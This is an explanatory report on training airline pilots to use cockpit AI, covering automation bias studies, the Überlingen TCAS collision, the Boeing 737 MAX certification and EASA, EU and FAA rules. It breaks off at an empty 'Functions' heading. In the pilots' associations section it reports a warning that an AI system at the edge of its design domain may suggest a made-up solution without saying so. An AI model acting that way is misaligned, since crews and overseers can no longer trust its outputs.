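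Diagnosis is slow when the crew don't know which indication to believe. The knowledge gaps described earlier contribute to this, as does self-doubt. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may feel behind and not suspect the machine. Startle can make this worse. Better mental models should help, but training can also remove much of the need to diagnose the problem before acting. Crews can learn to go around if indications disagree without explanation below a certain height, and work out the cause afterwards.

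Deciding whether to follow or override a recommendation is harder when nobody has made clear how much authority the system has. A pilot may have to explain a needless go-around but usually faces no consequences for accepting the system's guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA warn that sharing decisions with AI could blur responsibility, and that people may then act to avoid liability instead of choosing the best outcome. The associations are an interested party and offer no data on how often this happens. Their concern is reasonable, but training alone can't resolve it. The airline and the regulator have to specify who decides, so that pilots can practise working that way.

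A crew takes time to agree because one pilot flies while the other monitors, and the junior pilot may be the one who sees the problem. If a first officer asks "are we a bit left?", the pilots start discussing the problem, when a standard call of "go around" should get them to act. Training can make the standard call more likely. AI may make agreement harder. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* notes that a Level 2B system will be able to present arguments for the result it recommends, so the pilots might have to resolve a disagreement with the system as well as with each other.

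Acting is the easiest step to train because pilots can rehearse the movements until they need little thought. But practice cannot shorten the several seconds that jet engines take to reach high power from idle.

### What a few seconds of doubt cost

An airliner on the usual three-degree approach path at a ground speed of 140 knots descends about 740 feet a minute. It has about 40 seconds before it reaches the ground from 500 feet, and about 16 seconds from 200 feet.

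The times below are invented but plausible. For simplicity, the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate until the end of the last step, which slightly overstates the height it loses.

| | Prompt crew | Doubtful crew |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 s | 6 s |
| Diagnose | 3 s | 8 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 4 s |
| Agree | 2 s | 4 s |
| Act, until the descent stops | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 14 s | 27 s |
| Height left if the problem starts at 500 feet | About 330 feet | About 170 feet |
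| Height left if it starts at 200 feet | About 30 feet | None: 130 feet too late |

Both crews recover from 500 feet. From 200 feet, the prompt crew have just over two seconds to spare, so they would reach the ground if they hesitated for three seconds longer. A startled crew who lose 20 seconds descend nearly 250 feet before they begin to think clearly. These figures assume a normal descent; at 1,200 feet a minute, the Asiana aircraft's rate as it passed 500 feet, even the prompt crew would be too late from 200 feet.

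Deciding in advance helps crews override much sooner. If the doubtful crew have agreed before the approach that any disagreement means a go-around, diagnosis and decision might take two seconds instead of 12. Their override would then take 17 seconds, which is still about ten feet too late from 200 feet, so they would also have to notice the problem sooner. Both totals in the table are far longer than the four seconds or so that Boeing assumed 737 MAX pilots would take to respond to an uncommanded nose-down movement.

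A crew may have many minutes to decide on a diversion, but the extra time only prevents an error if they use it to check the recommendation. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often don't.

### Automation bias in the simulator

The clearest comparison of people with and without an automated aid used students, not pilots. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 80 students performing simple flight-like tasks, such as keeping a symbol on a moving target and pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

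The aid gave no message on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They seem to have stopped checking it without believing that checking was unnecessary. If pilots do the same, telling them how often a system fails won't be enough to calibrate their reliance on it.

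Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid improved their responses when it was right, which was most of the time, and worsened them when it was wrong. A good but imperfect cockpit system would probably have roughly the same effect.

Airline pilots showed the same bias. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which 25 pilots accustomed to computerised cockpits each flew a simulator alone. At several points the automation failed to carry out a change correctly, such as a change of altitude or heading, and no alert appeared. The pilots missed these failures a little over half the time, although the displays showed the correct information.

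The experiment also tested commission errors, using a false engine fire message. According to Aviation Today, the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, and the experimenters had reminded pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer if there were no other signs.

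This result probably overstates how readily pilots follow wrong outputs in general, because pilots train to respond quickly to engine fires, and ignoring a real one could be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But it does show how large the gap can be between what pilots know and what they do. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared, so a pilot's own account is poor evidence of whether they checked.

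Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. This may simply mean that careful pilots both feel more responsible and check more.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues compared professional two-pilot crews with pilots flying alone and found that automation bias and the false memories of the engine fire both persisted even with a second pilot present. Neither brief training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information had a measurable effect in that experiment.

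If two pilots each miss 55% of failures, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 30% of them ($0.55 \times 0.55$), so a crew should do much better than a single pilot. The lack of a clear benefit suggests that the misses were not independent. Both pilots look at the same displays, have learned from the same reliable system, and may each assume that the other is checking. One experiment can't show that a second pilot never helps, and airlines have since put more emphasis on monitoring. But a cross-check helps much only if the second pilot consults a different source of information, such as the radio landing aid in the taxiway example.

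### What AI adds

Researchers have also found automation bias in people using AI, mostly outside aviation. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from medical diagnosis, writing and other tasks. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions presented to them as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

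If pilots can accept a recommended diversion with one press but must enter an alternative by hand, the extra effort makes them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation (a commission error), particularly under high workload. Training can only partly compensate for this. Bengio and colleagues also report that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so an airline can't use error rates from a labelling task to predict its pilots' error rates. The aviation studies they cite concern systems without AI.

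EASA has set out which human errors it expects AI to affect. The middle column summarises its reasoning, and the cockpit examples are hypothetical.

| Error | What EASA expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | People accept a plausible but wrong output without examining it. This becomes more likely from Level 1B to 2A, and again from 2A to 2B | The crew accept a diversion airport whose only suitable runway is closed |
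| Omission error | People think the system is doing a task that is actually theirs | Nobody requests the latest weather |
| Slip, a wrong action by someone who intended the right one | Slips matter more because people have more outputs to acknowledge and approve | A pilot presses "accept" out of habit |
| Lapse, a failure of memory | People who rely heavily on AI forget to look up information | A pilot forgets to read the runway notices |
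| Mistake, a wrong judgement or plan | People misinterpret or misapply an output, or ignore other information | The crew use a fuel estimate for a route they are no longer flying |

EASA's omission error comes from confusion about who does what, so it differs slightly from the one in the experiments. A pilot could make both kinds of error with the same diversion assistant. Checking the system's work is the remedy for the kind in the experiments, while EASA's kind calls for a clear division of tasks.

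EASA expects that as AI becomes more reliable and more common, people will rely on it more without fully understanding its limits. Suppose a system gives a seriously wrong output once in 10,000 flights. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year would encounter one about every 25 years. Such a reliable system would give the pilot almost no experience of overriding it when it is wrong.

These are predictions, and EASA gives no error rates. The prediction about commission errors has the best support, because researchers have already seen such errors in pilots using conventional automation and in other people using AI. The prediction about slips is plausible, but whether it holds will depend heavily on how many approvals designers require.

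### Überlingen and the cost of not following

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is conventional automation that most airliners carry. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude. If it calculates a collision risk, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend.

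On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two stations, noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the first officer pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the crew continued to follow the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions, killing everyone on board.

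The Tupolev's crew had noticed the mismatch but had difficulty deciding which instruction had priority, and their manuals were unclear on this. German investigators found that the international rules and the operating instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and also blamed failures in air traffic control. A similar conflict had occurred seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb.

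The rule on resolution advisories is now much clearer. Switzerland's civil aviation office (FOCA) states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must respond to an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. The international rules make an exception where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. US guidance also lets crews decline an advisory if they are certain they can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it.

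Pilots still often fail to comply with TCAS resolution advisories (RAs). In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy core of European airspace to see how aircraft moved after an advisory. According to a summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, it analysed 1,176 advisories lasting more than eight seconds, and pilots are expected to respond to the first advisory within five seconds.

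After eight seconds, pilots had correctly followed only 38% of first advisories, according to FlightGlobal. They had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction. Pilots complied more often with some types of advisory when these lasted 12 seconds or longer. But for instructions to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted.

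These figures don't mean that most pilots decided to ignore TCAS. An aircraft that is climbing when it receives an instruction to descend keeps climbing until the pilot reverses it, so some of the "opposite" cases may have been late responses. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes two ways of scoring compliance. One, which produced the 38%, applies the required vertical speeds strictly, while the other gives credit to pilots who are still making a large change. Radar also can't show what the crew saw, heard or intended. Even with these allowances, many aircraft did not get the protection that TCAS should provide.

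Some reasons for poor compliance resemble those that delay an override. OPSGROUP, a network for people who work in flight operations, reports that crews may hesitate to climb when the aircraft is heavy and already near its maximum altitude. It recommends following the advisory as far as possible, since a weak response is safer than an opposite one. Gaps in training may contribute too. *TCAS RA Survey*, a study of advisories that pilots did not follow, found that only about 5% of the pilots involved reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a lack of training can't be the main explanation, although the content may have been poor. Pilots practised the less common advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time.

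A clear rule therefore removes most of the argument over authority, but pilots still have to notice, overcome surprise and fly the manoeuvre correctly.

### Why the TCAS rule may not suit other systems

An airline could write a similar rule for cockpit AI, telling pilots always to follow its recommendations. Whether that makes sense depends on how often the system is wrong and on the costs of each kind of error. Let $q$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $W$ the average harm from following a wrong one, and $R$ the average harm from rejecting a right one. If there is no time to check, following is better when:

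$$qW < (1-q)R$$

For TCAS, $R$ is very large because rejecting a correct advisory can lead to a collision. $W$ is usually small because most advisories change the aircraft's altitude by less than 500 feet, according to OPSGROUP. If $R$ were 1,000 times $W$, following advisories would be the better policy even if 99 in 100 were unnecessary. A wrong advisory could in principle cause a collision, but this would have to happen often to make rejecting advisories the better policy.

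A blanket rule also suits TCAS because pilots have only seconds to respond and usually have less information about the other aircraft than the system has. The aircraft they see from the window may not be the one that caused the advisory. The other crew may also be following a coordinated instruction, so a pilot who improvises can cancel out their manoeuvre, as happened at Überlingen.

Following a wrong recommendation from a diversion assistant could take the aircraft to a runway it can't safely use, while rejecting a right one may only mean landing at a less convenient airport. If following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, always following is worse than always rejecting once more than one recommendation in 11 is wrong. The crew also normally have time to compare the recommendation with the weather, runway and fuel data. If that takes two minutes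 and they have 30, checking is worthwhile even with a much lower error rate.

For a learned system, $q$ can also change sharply with the conditions. An assistant might be wrong in 1% of cases inside its design domain and 30% outside it. If one flight in 50 falls outside, the average error rate is below 2%. Under a rule based on that average, pilots would follow the assistant even outside its domain, where they should not. A better rule would depend on the conditions, but pilots would then have to recognise them, which is harder to train than a fixed response.

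ECA and IFALPA want AI systems to offer pilots options, with reasons and a level of confidence, and never a fixed outcome. That seems right for diversions, but it would be a poor design for an urgent collision warning, because choosing between options would use up the few seconds available. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFALPA itself joined the air traffic controllers' federation in a reminder that crews must act correctly and promptly on TCAS advisories.

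Runway overrun alerts are more like TCAS than like a diversion assistant, even when a neural network produces them. Rejecting a true alert is far more dangerous than obeying a false one, and a crew about to land have little time to check, so a rule to go around whenever the alert sounds in the air could be sensible. An airline that fits both systems would therefore need to teach crews to respond immediately to an overrun alert but to check the diversion assistant's recommendations carefully.

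## How a new cockpit system gets its training requirement

Crews need to learn different responses to an overrun alert and a diversion assistant, and someone has to decide how much practice each response needs. The airline writes the course, but the manufacturer and an authority have usually made the important decisions by then. The manufacturer has assumed how pilots will react when the system goes wrong, and the authority has set the minimum training. A mistake by either affects every airline that buys the aircraft.

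### From the design office to the classroom

The manufacturer's assumptions are part of its safety assessment. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and grade each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. European and American guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion.

The grade often depends on what engineers expect the pilots to do. An unwanted nose-down movement is a nuisance if the crew stop it at once and a catastrophe if they don't. Suppose a failure occurs at a rate $\lambda$ per flight hour, and a share $r$ of crews fail to deal with it in time. The accident rate is then:

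$$A = \lambda r$$

If engineers classify the failure as major and allow it once in 100,000 hours, the accident rate stays within one per billion hours only if no more than one crew in 10,000 responds wrongly. If one crew in ten responds wrongly, the accident rate is a thousand times that limit. Pilots in the automation bias experiment by Mosier and colleagues missed more than half of the silent failures. Their task was different, but the result is a reason to test whether crews respond almost perfectly before relying on that assumption.

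The authority then evaluates the system. In the United States, the FAA convenes a Flight Standardization Board, a group of its own pilots and training specialists. The board compares the new aircraft with one that pilots already fly. Test crews take the training the manufacturer proposes and then fly the new variant or a simulator, so the board can judge whether the training was enough. The board publishes a report that includes a minimum level of differences training, on a scale from A to E.

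| Level | How pilots learn the difference | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| A | By themselves | A bulletin or a revised page in the manual |
| B | With some instruction | A lecture, a video or a computer course |
| C | By practising with the system | A device that reproduces the system's controls and displays |
| D | By practising manoeuvres | A training device or simulator that can be flown |
| E | In a realistic flying environment | A full flight simulator or the aircraft, often for a new type rating |

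The board also sets levels for checking pilots and for keeping them current. An overrun alert might need only Level B, since airline pilots already know how to go around. A diversion assistant that crews have to question and correct would more likely need Level C.

Too low a level is risky because pilots may fail to apply what they learn from a bulletin, just as the pilots Sarter and Woods tested failed to apply what they knew. Manufacturers still have a strong reason to want a low level, since simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots off the roster.

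In Europe, the equivalent decisions form part of the operational suitability data, a package that the manufacturer has to submit with the aircraft's design and that EASA approves alongside it. The package includes the minimum syllabus for the type rating, the differences between variants (on the same A to E scale) and data for building simulators. Some elements are mandatory for airlines and others are recommendations. An FAA board's report is formally only guidance, but FAA inspectors use it when they decide whether to approve an airline's programme, so in practice airlines can't easily ignore it.

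The airline then compares the new equipment with what its pilots already fly, adds its own procedures and writes the course. It can teach more than the minimum, but it can hardly teach a failure that the manufacturer has not described. Before the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, for example, Boeing had left the MCAS flight-control software out of the pilot manual, so airlines did not train pilots to handle its failure.

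### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software at the centre of this case, followed rules that programmers had written and was not AI. When it received a false sensor value, it did what those rules specified. The case is relevant because a learned system follows the same route from design to pilot training.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to make it handle more like its predecessors. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement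 from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS used one sensor at a time. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B training for the MAX. It had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million an aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual, on the grounds that pilots would almost never encounter it, and the FAA agreed. That November, the technical pilot discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds too. The board that set the training level did not learn of this, and in 2017 it required Level B training in a report that did not mention MCAS. Pilots moved to the MAX after a computer course that took an hour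 or two.

In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The FAA's evaluation depended on receiving an accurate description of the system.

A separate flaw in Boeing's safety assessment was its assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight and counter it within about four seconds. Boeing graded the hazard as major on that basis. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests for the assessment reproduced the stabiliser's movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off a shaking control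 column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so a real crew would have to interpret several alarms at once.

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS as a contributing factor, along with the system's design, the faulty repair of the sensor and the crew's performance.

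The same aircraft had behaved the same way the previous evening. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta safely. So a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS, but for the system to be assessed as safe, almost every crew would have to.

Boeing and the FAA responded in November 2018 by reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS by name. These were written notices, roughly equivalent to Level A training.

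On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. US and French investigators later argued that the Ethiopian report had paid too little attention to the crew's handling of power and speed. Even if they are right, the crew's difficulties show that a written procedure can do little to prepare pilots for the physical effort and noise of a real failure.

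Authorities around the world grounded the MAX within days. In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess every case in which Boeing had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering all the alerts they would face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It asked for the same review of other airliners. It also recommended that the FAA work with human factors experts to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and set standards for systems that help crews identify the most important of several alerts.

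Boeing opposed compulsory simulator training until January 2020, then recommended it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, on condition that pilots first completed ground training and a simulator session. Pilots practised responding to MCAS, trimming by hand and dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once for each high-angle event. The regulators were right not to rely on training alone, since even well-trained crews will sometimes respond late.

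A US law enacted in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The law would cover cockpit AI that steers the aircraft, but it might not cover a system that only recommends an airport, unless the manufacturer expects that system's failure to have hazardous effects.

It is harder to identify how a learned system can fail, and test crews can try only a sample of the wrong outputs that airline pilots may eventually see.

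### EASA's guidance on training for AI

Issue 02 of the EASA concept paper, published in March 2024, is still the most detailed official text on training people to use aviation AI. It covers every part of aviation, so its "end users" include controllers and mechanics as well as pilots. Four of its items deal directly with training.

| Item | Who should act | What EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| ET-07 | The company seeking approval | Identify new competencies that users need, and deal with possible gaps in training |
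| ET-08 | The company seeking approval | Assess the risk of deskilling and reduce it through a training needs analysis and training |
| ORG-07 | Organisations that introduce AI | Adapt their training, including the competencies and the syllabus |
| ORG-08 | Organisations that operate the system, such as airlines | Ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI |

ET-07 and ET-08 are useful mainly because they require the manufacturer to look for training gaps during design, when it can still change a confusing display. An airline can only teach pilots to cope with one. Under another objective, CO-01, the manufacturer writes down the training, qualifications and skills it assumes users will have. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS would have been easier to challenge if they had been as visible to the FAA's training specialists.

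EASA also expects companies to set thresholds for checking whether their design assumptions still hold once a system is in service. In principle, an authority could then learn from routine data, rather than from an accident, that pilots respond more slowly than expected. This would work only if the company chose to measure pilots' responses as well as the network's accuracy.

ORG-07 is vaguer. Airlines should give users "the competencies needed to deal with the AI-based systems", but each airline has to work out what those are. EASA adds only a short list of awareness topics for both initial and recurrent programmes. It sensibly wants instructors, examiners and inspectors to learn about AI too, because an examiner who misunderstands a system can't reliably grade a pilot's use of it. Under ORG-08, airlines are meant to ensure that pilots' licences account for AI, which is odd because airlines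 don't issue licences and can't do this by themselves. National authorities would have to change the licensing requirements.

None of this is binding. In the paper's foreword, EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and says it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can refer to the objectives in an individual certification project, and a manufacturer that wants approval then has to deal with them. Airlines face no such project, so the two provisions addressed to them have less force. Under the ordinary rules, however, an airline that fits new equipment still has to provide differences training where its pilots need it, whether or not the equipment contains a neural network.

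The paper also sets a limit that affects what pilots will have to learn. Authorities grade aircraft components by how carefully companies must develop them, starting with level A for components whose failure could be catastrophic, then B for hazardous failures and C for major ones. EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, which should keep it out of functions where a single wrong output could destroy an aircraft.

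The MAX is a reason not to rely too heavily on this limit. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation as major because it expected pilots to respond quickly. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about how quickly pilots will respond could likewise place a dangerous learned function at level C, and the limit would not prevent it.

### European rules still in preparation

EASA intends to turn the concept paper into rules through project RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the project's terms of reference, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend. They include the regulations on aircrew and air operations, which contain the recurrent training rules.

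EASA split the work into two proposals and published the first for comment on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. This proposal sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics that could apply anywhere in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the training industry, quotes EASA as saying that it would not allow systems to keep learning during operations. Manufacturers would make changes offline and introduce them as documented updates, which would at least give airlines a definite point to ask whether pilots need new training.

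The first proposal doesn't amend the pilot training rules. EASA told Halldale that the second would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported in November that the second proposal would follow in 2026. It was not among EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* at the end of May, and in September Ryan said it was still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses. There was no sign of the second proposal by early December 2026, so any European requirement to train pilots specifically on AI is probably some way off.

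EASA has drafted a revision of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. The draft covers Level 3 systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap. As a consultation draft, it creates no duties for airlines, and Issue 02 remains the latest final edition.

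### How the EU's AI Act reaches the cockpit

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly applies to aircraft indirectly, because lawmakers did not want two sets of authorities certifying the same aircraft. *Article 108* therefore amends the EU's main aviation law. Under the amendment, the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. EASA's rulemaking project is largely a response to this duty.

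"Taken into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission and EASA have room to adapt the requirements to aviation, and an airline can't read its training duties straight from the Act. The requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, are also mostly about design. They include human oversight and clear instructions for users, and mention training as one way for a provider to reduce risk. The Act's more direct training duty, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, is in the next section, so Article 108 doesn't cover it.

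In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) corrected a gap in the coverage of Article 108 of the Act. It extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out in full. One of them is the article under which the Commission makes rules on air operations, including airlines' recurrent training. The Commission must therefore consider the Act's requirements when it writes operating rules for safety-related AI, though this still doesn't create a course for pilots.

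The same regulation weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way. Article 4 used to require companies that provide or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, these companies have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. One reason lawmakers gave was the burden on companies, especially small ones. In Halldale's article, a flight school's head of training still cites the older wording.

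Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that under the current duty companies can choose the training format and need no certificate, but should keep records and offer refresher training where systems or their uses change. The regulator also warns that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm. An airline could satisfy Article 4 with a short online course that would do little to help a pilot recognise a false detection.

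Article 4 may not apply to the most important cockpit systems. For high-risk AI in products covered by certain sectoral laws, including aviation law, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 4 isn't one of them. On that reading, an airline has a literacy duty for the chatbot in its offices but not for a certified safety system on its aircraft. This reading is disputable because the wording of the Act's entry for aviation law centers on unmanned aircraft. Either way, pilots' knowledge of a certified system will depend much more on aviation rules than on Article 4.

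### The United States

The FAA has no training requirement specific to cockpit AI. The closest guidance is Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management*, which the FAA issued in November 2022 with conventional automation in mind. It recommends that airlines train pilots to monitor and control the aircraft's path and energy, whether flying by hand or using automation. Advisory circulars are not binding, but airlines often follow them because they show what the FAA is likely to accept.

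Much of this guidance would suit a learned system that steers the aircraft. If pilots remain responsible for the flight path whatever is controlling it, they have a reason to watch the path itself as well as what the system reports about it. The circular is less helpful for a diversion assistant, which may give a wrong fact about an airport while the aircraft flies exactly as intended.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for approving AI and does not set pilot training requirements. It distinguishes between learned systems, which stay fixed in service, and learning systems, which continue to change. It also advises against treating AI as a person, whereas EASA describes its Level 2 as "human-AI teaming". This difference could eventually affect training, because a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to notice and report its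 own mistakes. It is unclear whether the FAA has published a revised roadmap in 2026.

American airlines would therefore introduce cockpit AI through the existing route, with a board's report and a level from A to E. That route is binding in practice and familiar to everyone involved. But the levels measure only how elaborate the training is, so a Level D session could consist entirely of flights on which the AI is right.

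### What pilots' associations want

ECA and IFALPA want authorities to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system, with dedicated training for the pilots who use it. They say pilots should understand how a system works and what its limits are, and be able to challenge its outputs. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed the crew. This would also help training, because instructors could build exercises from real errors instead of invented ones.

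Some of their other demands would restrict which systems reach the cockpit. The associations consider "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft. A strict reading could rule out even the small neural networks that ANAC has considered for overrun alerting. ECA also told Halldale that regulators should avoid giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. That is hard to reconcile with EASA's Level 2, which allows automatic decisions. The associations' argument about accountability is stronger. If an airline holds a pilot responsible for an outcome, the pilot needs enough knowledge and control to influence it.

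The position paper is much less specific about training than about certification. It mentions critical thinking, decision-making under stress and the use of intuition, but does not propose a syllabus, a number of hours or a way to grade pilots. EASA's guidance leaves each organisation to define its own competencies. Trainers therefore have no common framework for what a pilot who uses cockpit AI should be able to do. Two airlines with the same system could teach and grade quite different things, and a pilot who moved between them would have no recognised record of what they had learned.

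The frameworks that airlines use for evidence-based training already cover managing the flight path with automation, solving problems and making decisions, so pilots do not necessarily need a separate AI competency. An examiner could grade a pilot's use of a diversion assistant under the last two. The frameworks lack observable behaviours for AI use that are specific enough to grade, such as checking a recommended airport against a source that the assistant did not use, or noticing that the aircraft has left the system's design domain. Adding these to the existing competencies would probably be quicker than agreeing on a new one, and airlines could do it before EASA's second proposal arrives.

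## What a training programme for cockpit AI should cover

Airlines have to decide what pilots should know about each AI system before they can grade how pilots use it. A sensible syllabus would cover the system's functions, limitations and appropriate use, and each part would end with a task that the pilot can perform and an examiner can check. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a syllabus with airline pilots, so its contents have to come from official guidance, pilots' associations and research on conventional automation.

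### What the guidance asks for

EASA lists subjects that everyone involved in aviation AI should learn about, from designers and pilots to top management. It gives only headings, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of what an airline pilot could use from each subject.

| EASA's subject | What a pilot could use from it |
|---|---|
| Basic concepts of AI | A learned system can give a wrong output when nothing has failed |
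| Capability and levels of AI systems | Which tasks the system does and which remain the crew's |
| Human factors, including interaction and explainability | How automation bias works, and how to read an explanation or a confidence indication |
| Interface between AI systems | Whether one system feeds another, so that two displays can share an error |
| Ethics-based assessment | Who answers for a decision, and what the system records about the crew |
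| Safety management | How to report a wrong output |
| Information security | Which devices and data the crew may connect |

An airline could cover all seven in a general lecture that never mentions the system its pilots use. EASA's objective EXP-18 is more useful to a pilot. Under EXP-18, training should include procedures for handling warnings that conditions have left the design domain or that the system's confidence in an output is too low. Instructors can teach these procedures and examiners can grade pilots on them. But EXP-18 covers only problems that a monitor detects.

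In their December 2025 position, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA also warn about problems that no monitor reports. They say that at the edge of its design domain, a system may stop responding or may suggest a made-up solution without making this clear. Pilots who use a Level 2 system need practice in stopping automatic actions, though they would need little if AI offered only options, as the associations would like.

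Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, go further than EASA or the associations and call for a redesign of training as a whole. The paper is conceptual and presents no trial data, so it offers ideas about what to teach but no evidence that the teaching works. Its best idea is to treat a crew's confusion as behaviour an examiner can observe. A pilot who is unsure about an output says so, describes how it differs from what they expected, and acts to resolve the difference. The paper also gives more space to ethics and to cultural attitudes to authority than either EASA or the associations do.

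Ziakkas and colleagues want pilots to recognise "system drift" in AI that changes its internal workings as it operates. This fits approved systems badly, because networks in service will normally be frozen. Frozen networks can still perform worse when the world around them changes, for example when an airport repaints its runways or dirt builds up on a camera, and pilots should learn to expect this.

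### Functions

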